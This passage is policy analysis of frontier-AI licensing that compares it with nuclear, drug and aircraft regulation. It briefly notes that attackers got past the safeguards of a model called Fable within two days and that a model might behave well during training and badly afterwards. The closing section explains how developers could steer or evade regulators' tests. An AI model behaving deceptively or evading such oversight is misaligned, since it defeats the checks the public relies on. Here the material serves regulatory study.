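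A smaller calculation starts with the 71 reactors that utilities canceled from 1979 on. At 1,100 megawatts each, running 70% of the time, they would have generated about 480 terawatt-hours a year. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that air pollution from coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour. If the canceled reactors had replaced only coal, they would have prevented about 12,000 deaths and nearly half a billion tons of carbon dioxide a year. If regulation was decisive in a third of the cancellations, it would account for about 4,000 of those deaths a year, or 120,000 over 30 years.

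This estimate could be much too high or much too low. Some of the reactors would have replaced gas or added to the surplus, and American coal plants became cleaner, but the calculation also leaves out reactors that utilities never ordered because they expected trouble. Even a tenth of the figure would be thousands of deaths, among people who could not have known that a canceled reactor might have saved them. These deaths are the nuclear equivalent of the harm from a wrongful refusal.

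The safety gains are harder to measure. The NRC's *Three Mile Island Accident* says the changes "significantly enhanced U.S. reactor safety". The country has had no comparable meltdown since, but that is limited evidence that the changes worked. American reactors had accumulated about 600 reactor-years by the end of 1979, with one major meltdown, and about 2,400 more by 2003, with none. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, a single meltdown would still have had about a one-in-five chance of falling in the earlier period. Counting the years up to 2026 lowers that chance to roughly one in eight.

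Better operation may have been the more valuable result. American reactors produced 58% of their maximum possible output in 1979 and 88% in 2003. For the 2003 fleet, that improvement amounts to about 260 terawatt-hours a year, more than half of what the 71 canceled reactors would have generated. The training, inspections and sharing of incident reports that followed the accident probably contributed, along with the industry's own efforts and commercial pressure, in which case regulation made up for a good part of the electricity lost through cancellations it had helped cause.

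### Faster reviews since 2024

The law that created the NRC required it to ensure safety, and nobody at the agency had to answer for the effects of coal smoke. In terms of the earlier calculation, the agency counted the harm from a bad approval but almost none of the benefit from a good one, which biased it toward refusal. Congress tried to correct this with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. The act required the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing does not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy, and it reduced some of the hourly fees that applicants pay for the agency's reviews.

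President Trump went further in May 2025, blaming the NRC for the stall in an executive order. He wrote that only two reactors authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation, which is accurate but leaves out the licensed projects that companies abandoned. The order called for a final decision within 18 months on any new reactor and within 12 months on extending an existing reactor's license, and for a thorough revision of the commission's rules by November 2026. A companion order directed the Energy Department to authorize some test reactors outside the NRC's process.

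The order enforces the deadlines by capping the fees the NRC can collect for a review. The agency loses money if it is slow, but the reactor is not automatically approved. This is a useful alternative to OpenAI's 2026 blueprint, which lets a developer release its model after a missed deadline.

The NRC has since moved faster. In May 2025 it approved NuScale's revised design for a small reactor, and that summer it cleared the closed Palisades plant in Michigan to return to operation. In early 2026 it issued a construction permit for TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, about two years after the company applied. An NRC panel is overseeing the restart of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, now named the Crane Clean Energy Center.

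Faster review will have limited benefits. If the Vogtle review had taken 18 months, the project would have saved about two and a half years out of sixteen. TerraPower will still need an operating license, and nobody will know for years whether the quicker reviews missed anything. Officials under a deadline may also ask fewer questions about unfamiliar designs, which need the most scrutiny.

### What carries over to AI

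The number of refusals would be a poor measure of how much an AI licensing authority had blocked. The NRC's effect came mostly through delay and added cost, and most of the evidence for that effect comes from utilities' explanations of why they gave up on projects. An AI authority could collect similar evidence from the start by publishing how long each review takes and which applications developers withdraw, and by asking developers why they withdrew them.

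Changing the rules for projects already under way would also be a danger in AI licensing. A developer halfway through an expensive training run might learn that the authority now requires different training data, and have to start again. One remedy, based on the combined license, is to fix the tests and pass marks before the work begins. An authority could also certify a safeguard once and accept it in later models. It would need an exception for newly discovered dangers, as the NRC has for its certified designs, because the people writing the tests will sometimes focus on the wrong risks, as reactor regulators did when they concentrated on large pipe breaks and gave too little attention to small valve failures.

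The 1979 licensing pause held up reactors that had nothing to do with Three Mile Island, and a single AI incident could stall the whole AI industry in the same way. A pause as long as the one in 1979 would do much more harm in AI, because ten months is about 2% of a reactor's initial 40-year license but longer than a frontier model's useful life. An AI authority therefore has more reason than the NRC did to limit a pause to models that share the fault.

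Nuclear costs rose so much partly because utilities had to pay for each new rule at every plant. An AI developer trains a model once and can copy it for almost nothing, so the cost of a safety requirement is spread over all its users. A $100 million test would add about 50 cents per person for a model with 200 million users. Repairs are also cheaper. Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable within three weeks, whereas changing a reactor can mean breaking up concrete. If an AI authority kept its reviews short, its rules would be much less likely to price the technology out of the market.

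Demand for AI is also stronger than demand for new reactors was in 1979. Utilities then had more power plants than they needed, which makes it hard to separate the NRC's effect from the market's. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing for AI, so if releases stalled soon after a licensing law took effect, there would be good reason to suspect the law.

However, the ease of copying models makes a wrongful approval more dangerous. A reactor accident happens at one site, and officials can evacuate the area and inspect similar plants before they fail, whereas a flaw in a model exists in every copy. A developer can correct the copies on its own servers, but neither it nor a regulator can correct copies made from stolen or published weights.

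## Drug approval by the FDA as a model for AI licensing

Gary Marcus modeled the AI license he proposed to the Senate in 2023 on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The comparison is attractive because the FDA judges a finished product mainly on experiments, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to judge a reactor largely on designs and calculations. The FDA has also both approved harmful drugs and delayed or rejected beneficial ones, and economists have argued for more than fifty years about the balance between these errors.

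### How a drug gets approved

A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and in animals. Before testing it in people, the company sends the FDA the results and a plan for the trials. The trials may begin 30 days later unless the FDA orders a hold, so they don't need explicit approval at this stage.

Human trials normally have three phases. In phase 1, between 20 and 100 people take the drug so that researchers can find a safe dose. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, which gives researchers a first idea of whether it works and what side effects it has. In phase 3, researchers randomly assign several hundred to a few thousand patients to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. By the FDA's rough figures, 70% of drugs get through phase 1, a third of those get through phase 2, and a little over a quarter of those get through phase 3. Only about 6% get through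 all three, so companies abandon most bad drugs before the FDA has to reject them.

The company then applies for approval. The FDA can refuse to accept an incomplete application. Otherwise it classes the drug as "priority" if it seems likely to be a significant advance, or "standard" if not, and aims to decide within six or ten months. At this stage, the drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, even if the agency takes longer than planned. If reviewers find problems, they list them in a letter, and the company can fix them and start another round of review. Testing and review together take more than a decade on average, according to GAO, Congress's auditing office.

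The FDA approves a drug for particular uses and can attach conditions, such as a prominent warning or limits on distribution. Since 2007 it has also been able to order further studies after approval, although *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies* (Mezher, 2017) reports a dispute over whether the agency makes companies finish them. The FDA can withdraw a drug, but manufacturers usually do so themselves because selling a drug known to be dangerous would ruin them.

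Withdrawals give a rough idea of how often the FDA wrongly approves a drug. *How safe are new drugs?* puts the share of new drugs later withdrawn at 4.2% in Canada and cites a US figure of 2.9%, or 16 of 548. Nobody has a comparable figure for wrongful refusals.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Congress gave the FDA most of its powers after disasters. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid medicine after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The 1938 law that followed required companies to submit proof of safety, but according to the National Academies, they could begin marketing after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

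In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already widely used abroad. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer in charge, found the evidence of safety weak and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. Late in 1961, doctors in other countries linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide injured thousands of children worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where the company had given it to doctors for trials.

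Kelsey was worried about nerve damage and did not know about the birth defects. Her refusals worked because they delayed approval until decisive evidence came from countries that had allowed the drug. A delay in releasing a frontier model would teach officials much less if no one else had a similar model in use, unless testers kept working on it in the meantime.

In 1962 Congress passed a law that ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the law's effects in 1973, using the pattern of earlier drug introductions to predict how many there would have been without it. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. Peltzman found little sign that the law had reduced the share of ineffective drugs, and he compared the net loss to consumers to a tax of 5%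 to 10% on their drug purchases.

Defenders of the law replied that many of the missing drugs would not have worked. Their best evidence is the FDA's review of products that companies introduced between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective, or about 30%. Peltzman had measured quality largely by what doctors and patients kept buying, but a patient who recovers cannot easily tell whether the drug was responsible, which is why researchers run trials.

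If 30% of the missing drugs were useless, the law still kept out about 17 useful ones a year. That figure is probably too high, because introductions had begun to fall before 1962 and new drugs also became scarcer in Britain, which had no such law. The companies' weakest candidates were also the most likely to disappear. The reply therefore reduces Peltzman's estimate considerably but does not eliminate the loss of useful drugs.

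### Why officials fear one error more

When the FDA approves a harmful drug, the victims are identifiable people with doctors and lawyers, and journalists can ask the agency why it approved the drug. Deaths caused by a delay are harder to trace to the FDA because the patients die of the disease they already had. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay from the free-market foundation FEE, describes these patients as lying in an "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center, which also favors lighter regulation, argues that fear of blame has led the agency to demand certainty that products will cause no harm.

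Suppose a drug would save 5,000 lives a year and has a one-in-ten chance of killing 1,000 people before anyone notices. Approving it now would be expected to save far more lives than it takes. But an official who expects blame for the 1,000 deaths and no credit for the 5,000 lives saved will still ask for another year of trials. Even a diligent, caring official could do this, because nobody outside the agency will ever see the benefit.

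This bias weakens when people harmed by delay can organize. In the 1980s, AIDS patients knew which drugs were awaiting approval and protested publicly. Olson (2002), in *How Have User Fees Affected FDA*, reports that reviews averaged about two and a half years from 1980 to 1992, and that complaints from AIDS activists, other patients and drug companies led Congress to speed them up.

An AI authority would probably face a different pattern of blame than the FDA. Developers are rich and vocal, and people who had used Fable for three days knew what they had lost when the government forced it offline, so a wrongful refusal may attract more attention than it does in medicine. A wrongful approval may attract less attention because the harm can be harder to trace. Doctors could trace thalidomide's unusual injuries to one drug, but a hospital hit by ransomware may never learn which model helped the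 attackers. An AI authority might therefore feel less pressure to refuse than the FDA does, except after a disaster that investigators clearly trace to a model.

### A different threshold for each disease

A phase 3 trial can make a useless drug look effective by chance. The FDA conventionally accepts a 2.5% risk of this, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked what risk the FDA should accept to minimize total harm to patients.

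An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method. Let N be the number of patients, α the chance of approving a useless drug, and β the chance of rejecting one that works. Let c₁ be the harm to each patient from a useless drug's side effects, and c₂ the harm from going without a useful one. If half of all tested drugs work, then

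expected harm = ½ × N × c₁ × α + ½ × N × c₂ × β + harm from the trial itself

A stricter approval threshold lowers the chance of approving a useless drug (α) but raises the chance of rejecting a useful one (β). A larger trial lowers both, but it exposes more people to a possibly useless drug and delays a useful one for everyone else. A computer can find the threshold and trial size that minimize total harm.

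Montazerhodjat and Lo set c₁ at 0.07 for every disease, on a scale where 1 is death, using national data on harm from medical treatment. They based c₂ on the deaths and disability that each disease caused in 2010.

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best threshold (α) | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
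| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

In the final version, the best threshold ranges from 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and from 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. In the 2015 version, it was looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases studied. Working backward from the usual standard of a 2.5% threshold and a 90% chance of detecting a useful drug, Montazerhodjat and Lo found that it would be right for a mild disease affecting about 17,500 Americans.

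Critics of the FDA quote the figure for pancreatic cancer more often than the one for diabetes, where the same method gives a stricter threshold. The results depend heavily on the assumption that half of tested drugs work. If only one in three did, the formula above would give a best threshold of about 13% for pancreatic cancer. If one in ten did, it would give about 4%. The method also leaves out the money patients spend on useless drugs and the weaker incentive for companies to develop good ones. Even so, the best threshold should vary with the severity of the disease.

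The FDA has moved only a little in this direction. It reviews drugs for serious diseases faster and sometimes accepts early signs of benefit, as it did in 2021 with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. But Montazerhodjat and Lo found no evidence that these programs use a different statistical threshold. Draft guidance on newer statistical methods still starts from the conventional error rate, according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026).

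An AI authority could set a different threshold for each danger from the start, unlike China's filing rule, which applies the same pass mark to every kind of forbidden question.

### Deadlines and user fees

The 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act made companies pay for the review of their drugs, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines. It promised to decide 90% of applications on time, at first within 12 months for standard drugs and 6 for priority ones, and risked losing the fees if it did not. Congress cut the standard deadline to 10 months in 1997.

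GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002) reports that the FDA used user fees to hire about 77% more reviewers, and that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. For standard drugs with entirely new ingredients, however, the time rose from about 13 months to 20 after 1998. A university study in *Health Affairs* found that the fee program had no effect on approval times, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003), so other factors may explain part of the drop. The same study found no evidence that larger companies got special treatment.

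Deadlines also changed when the FDA made its decisions. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the approval rate fell to a twelfth of its peak by the eighth month. This peak did not exist before the deadlines.

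Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that hurried reviewers cut short the final discussions about labels and managing risks. They also point out that a missed deadline is obvious at once, while the damage from a poor decision emerges slowly, if at all.

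FDA economists dispute this result. The agency found errors in an earlier version of the study, and Carpenter published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed cases make a large difference. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reanalyzed the 2012 study with corrected data and additional explanatory factors, and found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant".

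Evidence unrelated to the deadlines supports Carpenter's side. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea made nearly 19% of their approvals in December. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these rushes were associated with more hospitalizations and deaths, even compared with similar drugs. Cohen and colleagues think officials want to finish pending work before these dates, and that they approve drugs rather than reject them because outsiders count approvals but see side effects only years later.

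This is nearly the opposite of the invisible graveyard. Officials seem to respond to whatever outsiders will notice first, whether a scandal, a missed deadline or a low number of approvals for the year.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not measure what patients gained from getting drugs sooner. GAO found that safety withdrawals rose only slightly, from 3.10% of approved drugs in the eight years before the 1992 law to 3.47% in the eight years after. Comparing four-year periods shows a larger rise, from 1.56% to 5.34%, though the FDA objected that there were too few withdrawals to prove much. Approving hundreds of drugs about a year sooner probably did more good than the extra withdrawn drugs did harm. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and two other colleagues proposed in 2008 to get the speed with less of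 the harm by relying more on staff and less on deadlines.

Fees from drug companies have become the main source of money for drug review. They covered about half of the cost in 2008 and 77% in fiscal 2025, when the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* shows $1.36 billion from fees and about $0.40 billion from general taxation. The fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million that year, according to Eglovitch (2025), in *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*. The FDA negotiates its goals with the industry every five years, and in August 2026 it published a proposal for 2028 to 2032. The proposal keeps the existing review timelines, according to the trade group BIO's *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026).

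An AI authority that spent $100 million a year reviewing ten models would have to charge $10 million per application, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. But the authority, like the proposed body modeled on FINRA, would depend on a handful of companies for its fees, while the FDA collects from a whole industry.

A deadline for AI would have to be much shorter than ten months, which makes rushed approvals more likely. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators recheck drugs they approve during busy periods before making the approval final. An AI authority could do the same with a limited release, letting a few organizations use the model while officials recheck a decision they made in the last week before the deadline.

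### The "Certified Safe" scheme

*Certified Safe* (2024) offers a detailed plan for applying this kind of regulation to AI. The plan takes most of its structure from aircraft certification and some of its principles from drug trials. A new Federal AI Administration would oversee any model that a developer planned to train with more than 10^26 computing operations. The model would pass through five phases, with an official decision at the end of each.

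| Phase | What the developer does | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Discusses the project and reports how much computing it will use | Whether the model needs a license |
| Before training | Submits the design, a timetable, predicted abilities, and safety and security plans | Whether training may begin |
| Training | Trains under monitoring and plans the safety experiments | Which requirements the finished model must meet |
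| Showing compliance | Runs the experiments | Whether the model may go on the market, and under what conditions |
| After deployment | Keeps up the required safeguards | Whether to demand changes or a recall |

The most original part is that a developer would have to forecast, with a margin of error, how well the model will perform at several points during training. Forecasting too high would mean installing unnecessary safeguards, and forecasting too low could lead to a pause, so the developer would have good reason to be accurate. This partly deals with the weakness of a license to train, which is that officials have to judge a model that does not exist yet. If the model's abilities began to exceed the forecast, officials would know before training finished.

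*Certified Safe* acknowledges several weaknesses in its plan. Nobody has a complete list of requirements that would guarantee safety, or reliable experiments for each one. A developer could report false results, use an unapproved model internally, or release a different model from the one it had tested. The computing threshold may also become outdated. The paper notes that a 7-billion-parameter model from late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

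*Certified Safe* assumed that developers release a new generation of models every one or two years, but they now do so every few months, so its timetable is already out of date. The same few experts at the regulator would be reviewing the training plan for one model while still testing the previous one.

Later work has changed some of the stages. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* considers separate approvals for training a model, publishing its weights and selling access to it, which would allow a stricter standard for publishing weights. It also argues that an approval scheme would probably survive a First Amendment challenge because it gives developers procedures for contesting a decision.

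### What would count as a trial

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell doubt that drug-style approval would suit frontier models if lawmakers copied it without changes. The product is hard to define, since several companies may build, adapt and sell versions of the same model. Nobody knows all the harms to look for. A model's harms can also reach people who never used it, whereas a drug mostly harms those who take it. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that better testing and experience with milder rules could overcome some of these problems.

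The hardest problem is designing an experiment whose result would justify a license. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain side effect, reviewers can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. If a model refuses 3,000 dangerous requests, officials can draw the same conclusion only about requests of the same kind. Unlike a drug, a model also faces attackers who search for wording that gets past its safeguards, and Amazon's researchers found such wording within two days of Fable's release. *Certified Safe* adds that a model might behave well during training and badly afterwards, which a drug cannot do.

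Some tests of AI models resemble drug trials. Researchers can give a difficult biological task to two groups of people, only one of which has access to the model, and compare the results. OpenAI ran such a trial of GPT-4 in January 2024 with 50 experts and 50 students, dividing each set into two groups. It found improvements too small to be statistically significant.

Unlike a small drug trial, a small trial of this kind favors approval. A drug company has to show that its product has an effect, so a trial too small to detect one leads to refusal. An AI developer wants to show that its model adds nothing to an attacker's abilities, and a trial too small to detect an effect seems to support that. With 25 people in each group, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is very large. By Montazerhodjat and Lo's figures,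 reliably detecting an effect of one-eighth of a standard deviation takes about 1,345 people per group. A licensing authority should therefore require the developer to rule out a dangerous improvement of a stated size, and treat an inconclusive trial as a failure.

Testing in 2026 only partly resolves this doubt. The limited releases of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 resembled the widening phases of a drug trial, but officials had not published what they were measuring or what result would end the preview. Drug companies must specify both in advance, so they cannot choose a flattering measure after seeing the results. Anthropic provided something like a control group when it ran Amazon's tests on other companies' models, but only after the government had acted.

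### Changes after release

A manufacturer cannot freely alter an approved drug. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) explains that regulators in the EU and Britain require only notification for minor changes but approval for changes that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness. A company making a generic copy has to show that it is equivalent to the original. By analogy, a licensing authority could require anyone who substantially modifies an approved model to show that it still meets the original safety benchmarks.

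Sorting changes into minor and major is harder for AI models than for drugs. A new coating on a tablet rarely turns it into a different drug, but a modest amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards. The rule also depends on the regulator knowing who is making the changes, which is impossible for a model with published weights.

The FDA has little experience with frontier AI. It has cleared many medical devices that use AI, but most are narrow systems whose performance reviewers can check. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the FDA's power to correct mistakes as strong, but notes that the agency has authorized no generative AI device and may lack the tools to evaluate one.

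In 2026 the US government reviewed Anthropic's repairs to Fable before letting it return, which shows that officials can check a change within weeks. But there is no public rule on which changes to a released model need a new review, so a developer that improves its safeguards every week cannot tell when it needs one.

### When the developer knows more

Drug companies also know more than the regulator, and they pay for and run their own trials. To compensate, the FDA agrees on the trial design beforehand, inspects trial sites and has its own statisticians reanalyze the patient data. It can do this because the methods are standard and thousands of its staff understand them. User fees and general funds paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time employees in drug review in fiscal 2025, whereas the EU's AI Office had 40 people working on AI safety earlier in 2026.

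Government testers have made more progress on this problem than on the other two. CAISI and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first repairs to Fable, so they were not simply accepting the company's account. The European Commission can now demand employee-level access to a model. However, the warning about Fable came from Amazon, and the US government has not published its own tests. When the FDA approves a new drug, it publishes its reviewers' analyses, so outside scientists can look for what the reviewers missed.

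## The Boeing 737 MAX and regulatory capture

While the FDA's own statisticians reanalyze the data in drug applications, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed within about two years, killing 346 people.

### How Boeing checked its own aircraft

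Before a manufacturer can sell an airliner in the United States, the FAA must certify that the design meets its safety rules. Congress lets the agency delegate the checks. Under a program dating from 2005, Boeing employees inspect and test the company's designs on the FAA's behalf, and Boeing pays and supervises them. The FAA intended to delegate routine items and keep novel or safety-critical ones for its own engineers.

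Regulators have good reasons to delegate certification work to manufacturers. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone in government, other countries' regulators delegate too, and US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. But the FAA delegated much more of the MAX's certification than it had planned. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the agency delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. If a dangerous flaw had been equally likely to fall within any of the 91 tasks, the FAA's own engineers would have had a 13% chance of examining it. Keeping the riskiest tasks should have improved those odds, but the agency also delegated the safety documents for the system that later caused the crashes.

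About 45 FAA employees, 24 of them engineers, oversaw 1,500 Boeing delegates across five aircraft programs. A month before the MAX's certification, unions representing FAA staff warned against assuming that a company with so much money at stake would always judge its own designs correctly. The unions had their members' jobs to protect, but two fatal MAX crashes soon supported their warning.

### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

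The MAX was the twelfth variation on an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down without any command from the pilots when a sensor indicates the wings are meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

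Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS look minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737, which could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might lead to more certification work and training. One of the FAA's delegates agreed to this plan.

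In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four delegates knew about the test, but the committee's staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail stabilizer. Hours after its managers approved the change, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Courthouse News reports that government flight-test staff knew, but that the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. Boeing never submitted certification documents for the stronger version, according to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).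 In June 2016, a delegate warned colleagues at Boeing about the danger of a faulty sensor. They dismissed the concern, and the delegate did not take it to the FAA.

### Two crashes and a late grounding

In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down, until an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The following day another crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

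In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157 people.

Regulators grounded the aircraft in this order:

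| Date in 2019 | What regulators did |
|---|---|
| March 11 | China grounded the MAX. The FAA told other countries that it had no data to justify acting. |
| March 12 | Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had joined China by this date, and the European Union followed. In the evening the FAA's acting head still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". |
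| March 13 | Canada grounded the MAX, and then the United States did. |

Boeing had to show that the aircraft was safe before the FAA certified it, but after two crashes the FAA wanted proof that it was dangerous before grounding it. An agency that withdraws a certificate also has to admit that it may have been wrong to grant it. Other countries' regulators had less to admit, because they had relied largely on the FAA's review when they let the MAX fly. They had no better evidence than the FAA, but each could act alone, and within three days of the second crash the United States was nearly the last major country still flying the aircraft.

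A sole licensing authority has no other regulator to correct its mistakes. If most countries came to rely on an American license for frontier models, they would be in the same position as foreign aviation regulators in 2017, none of whom caught the flaw in MCAS before people died. The European Commission could correct an American mistake only if its officials tested models themselves instead of accepting the American result.

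### Four routes to capture

The House committee's staff blamed the FAA's weak oversight on regulatory capture. Capture can happen because the regulator depends on the companies it oversees for knowledge or funding, because staff move between the agency and the companies, or because politicians want quick approvals.

The evidence for dependence on Boeing's knowledge is by far the strongest. In February 2021 the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the agency had relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant, and Boeing did not list MCAS. *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* (Dowling, 2021) adds that some Boeing engineers approved designs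 they had worked on. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had felt "undue pressure".

People disagree about whether the 737 MAX case was regulatory capture. The inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, and the House committee's senior Republicans made the same point in a statement carried by AJOT. After the first crash, the FAA office that oversees Boeing drafted a review that found no violation. Even independent officials can approve a danger they don't know about. They need more engineers and a right to the company's test results, which conflict-of-interest rules would not give them.

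Other decisions look more like capture in the ordinary sense. FAA managers sided with Boeing when the agency's specialists objected to the MAX's rudder cables and to the lightning protection on Boeing's 787. Neither dispute concerned MCAS. In a 2020 survey, 56% of the agency's certification staff thought outside influence was too strong and was affecting safety.

The evidence for a "revolving door" is weaker. Ali Bahrami worked for an aircraft manufacturer, then for the FAA, and then from 2013 for a trade group that represents Boeing. He returned to the FAA as its head of aviation safety in July 2017, four months after the agency certified the MAX, so he played no part in that decision. He later told the committee's staff that he did not know the details of the estimate of 15 more crashes and did not recall talking to Boeing about the MAX between the two accidents. Emails show that he and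 a Boeing executive had scheduled a call about Lion Air, but it is unclear whether they spoke. This evidence suggests that he was badly informed, but does not show that he favored Boeing.

Boeing paid the salaries of the employees to whom the FAA delegated certification work on the MAX, which may have created a stronger conflict of interest than any fee. Fees do not explain the MAX case, because the FAA does not depend on payments from manufacturers the way the FDA depends on payments from drug companies.

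Congress pushed for faster certification indirectly. In 2012 it told the FAA to work with industry on problems with certification, and the agency responded by expanding delegation and reorganizing to approve products faster. Lawmakers therefore encouraged the system that the House committee later condemned. The pressure to finish the MAX quickly came mainly from Boeing, which was competing with the Airbus A320neo and kept a countdown clock in a conference room.

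### What the reforms achieved

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. During the FAA's review, Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure, according to an investigation by Senate Commerce Committee staff. Congress passed a law that December requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. The law also allows larger penalties, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Earlier penalties were small relative to Boeing's profits. In 2015, Boeing settled 13 enforcement cases for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement, when its gross profit was well over $10 billion a year.

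The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations from 2021. By mid-2026 two were still open, both central to the MAX case. One would update the rule for adding new technology to old designs, and the other would set clear procedures for the FAA group that reviews pilot training.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight, without serious injuries. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and stopped Boeing from expanding production, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*. The agency had become much quicker to act after an accident but was still poor at preventing one. FLYING's *DOT Audit* reports that the inspector general found the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production lines "not effective".

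The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again on alternating weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. After eight months, production quality was similar in both sets, according to FAA (2026), and Boeing got the power back in full on July 20, 2026. Alternating is a good way to test a delegate, but Boeing knew about the comparison and had reason to be careful until it ended. The test also covered only whether an aircraft matched its design, whereas the MAX crashed because its design was wrong.

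### The same routes in AI

An AI licensing authority would be at least as dependent on developers as the FAA was on Boeing. Its testers would need the developer's model, engineers who can explain it, and enough computing power to run thousands of trials. Anthropic promised US officials all three when the ban on Fable ended.

Each kind of help gives the developer some control over the test. A company that supplies the computing power can limit how many attacks the testers try. If its engineers interpret the results, they are in much the same position as the Boeing engineers who approved their own designs. Control over access is the hardest problem to fix because testers can examine only what they know about. A developer that wanted to avoid a full review could describe a new ability as a minor update, as Boeing did with MCAS.

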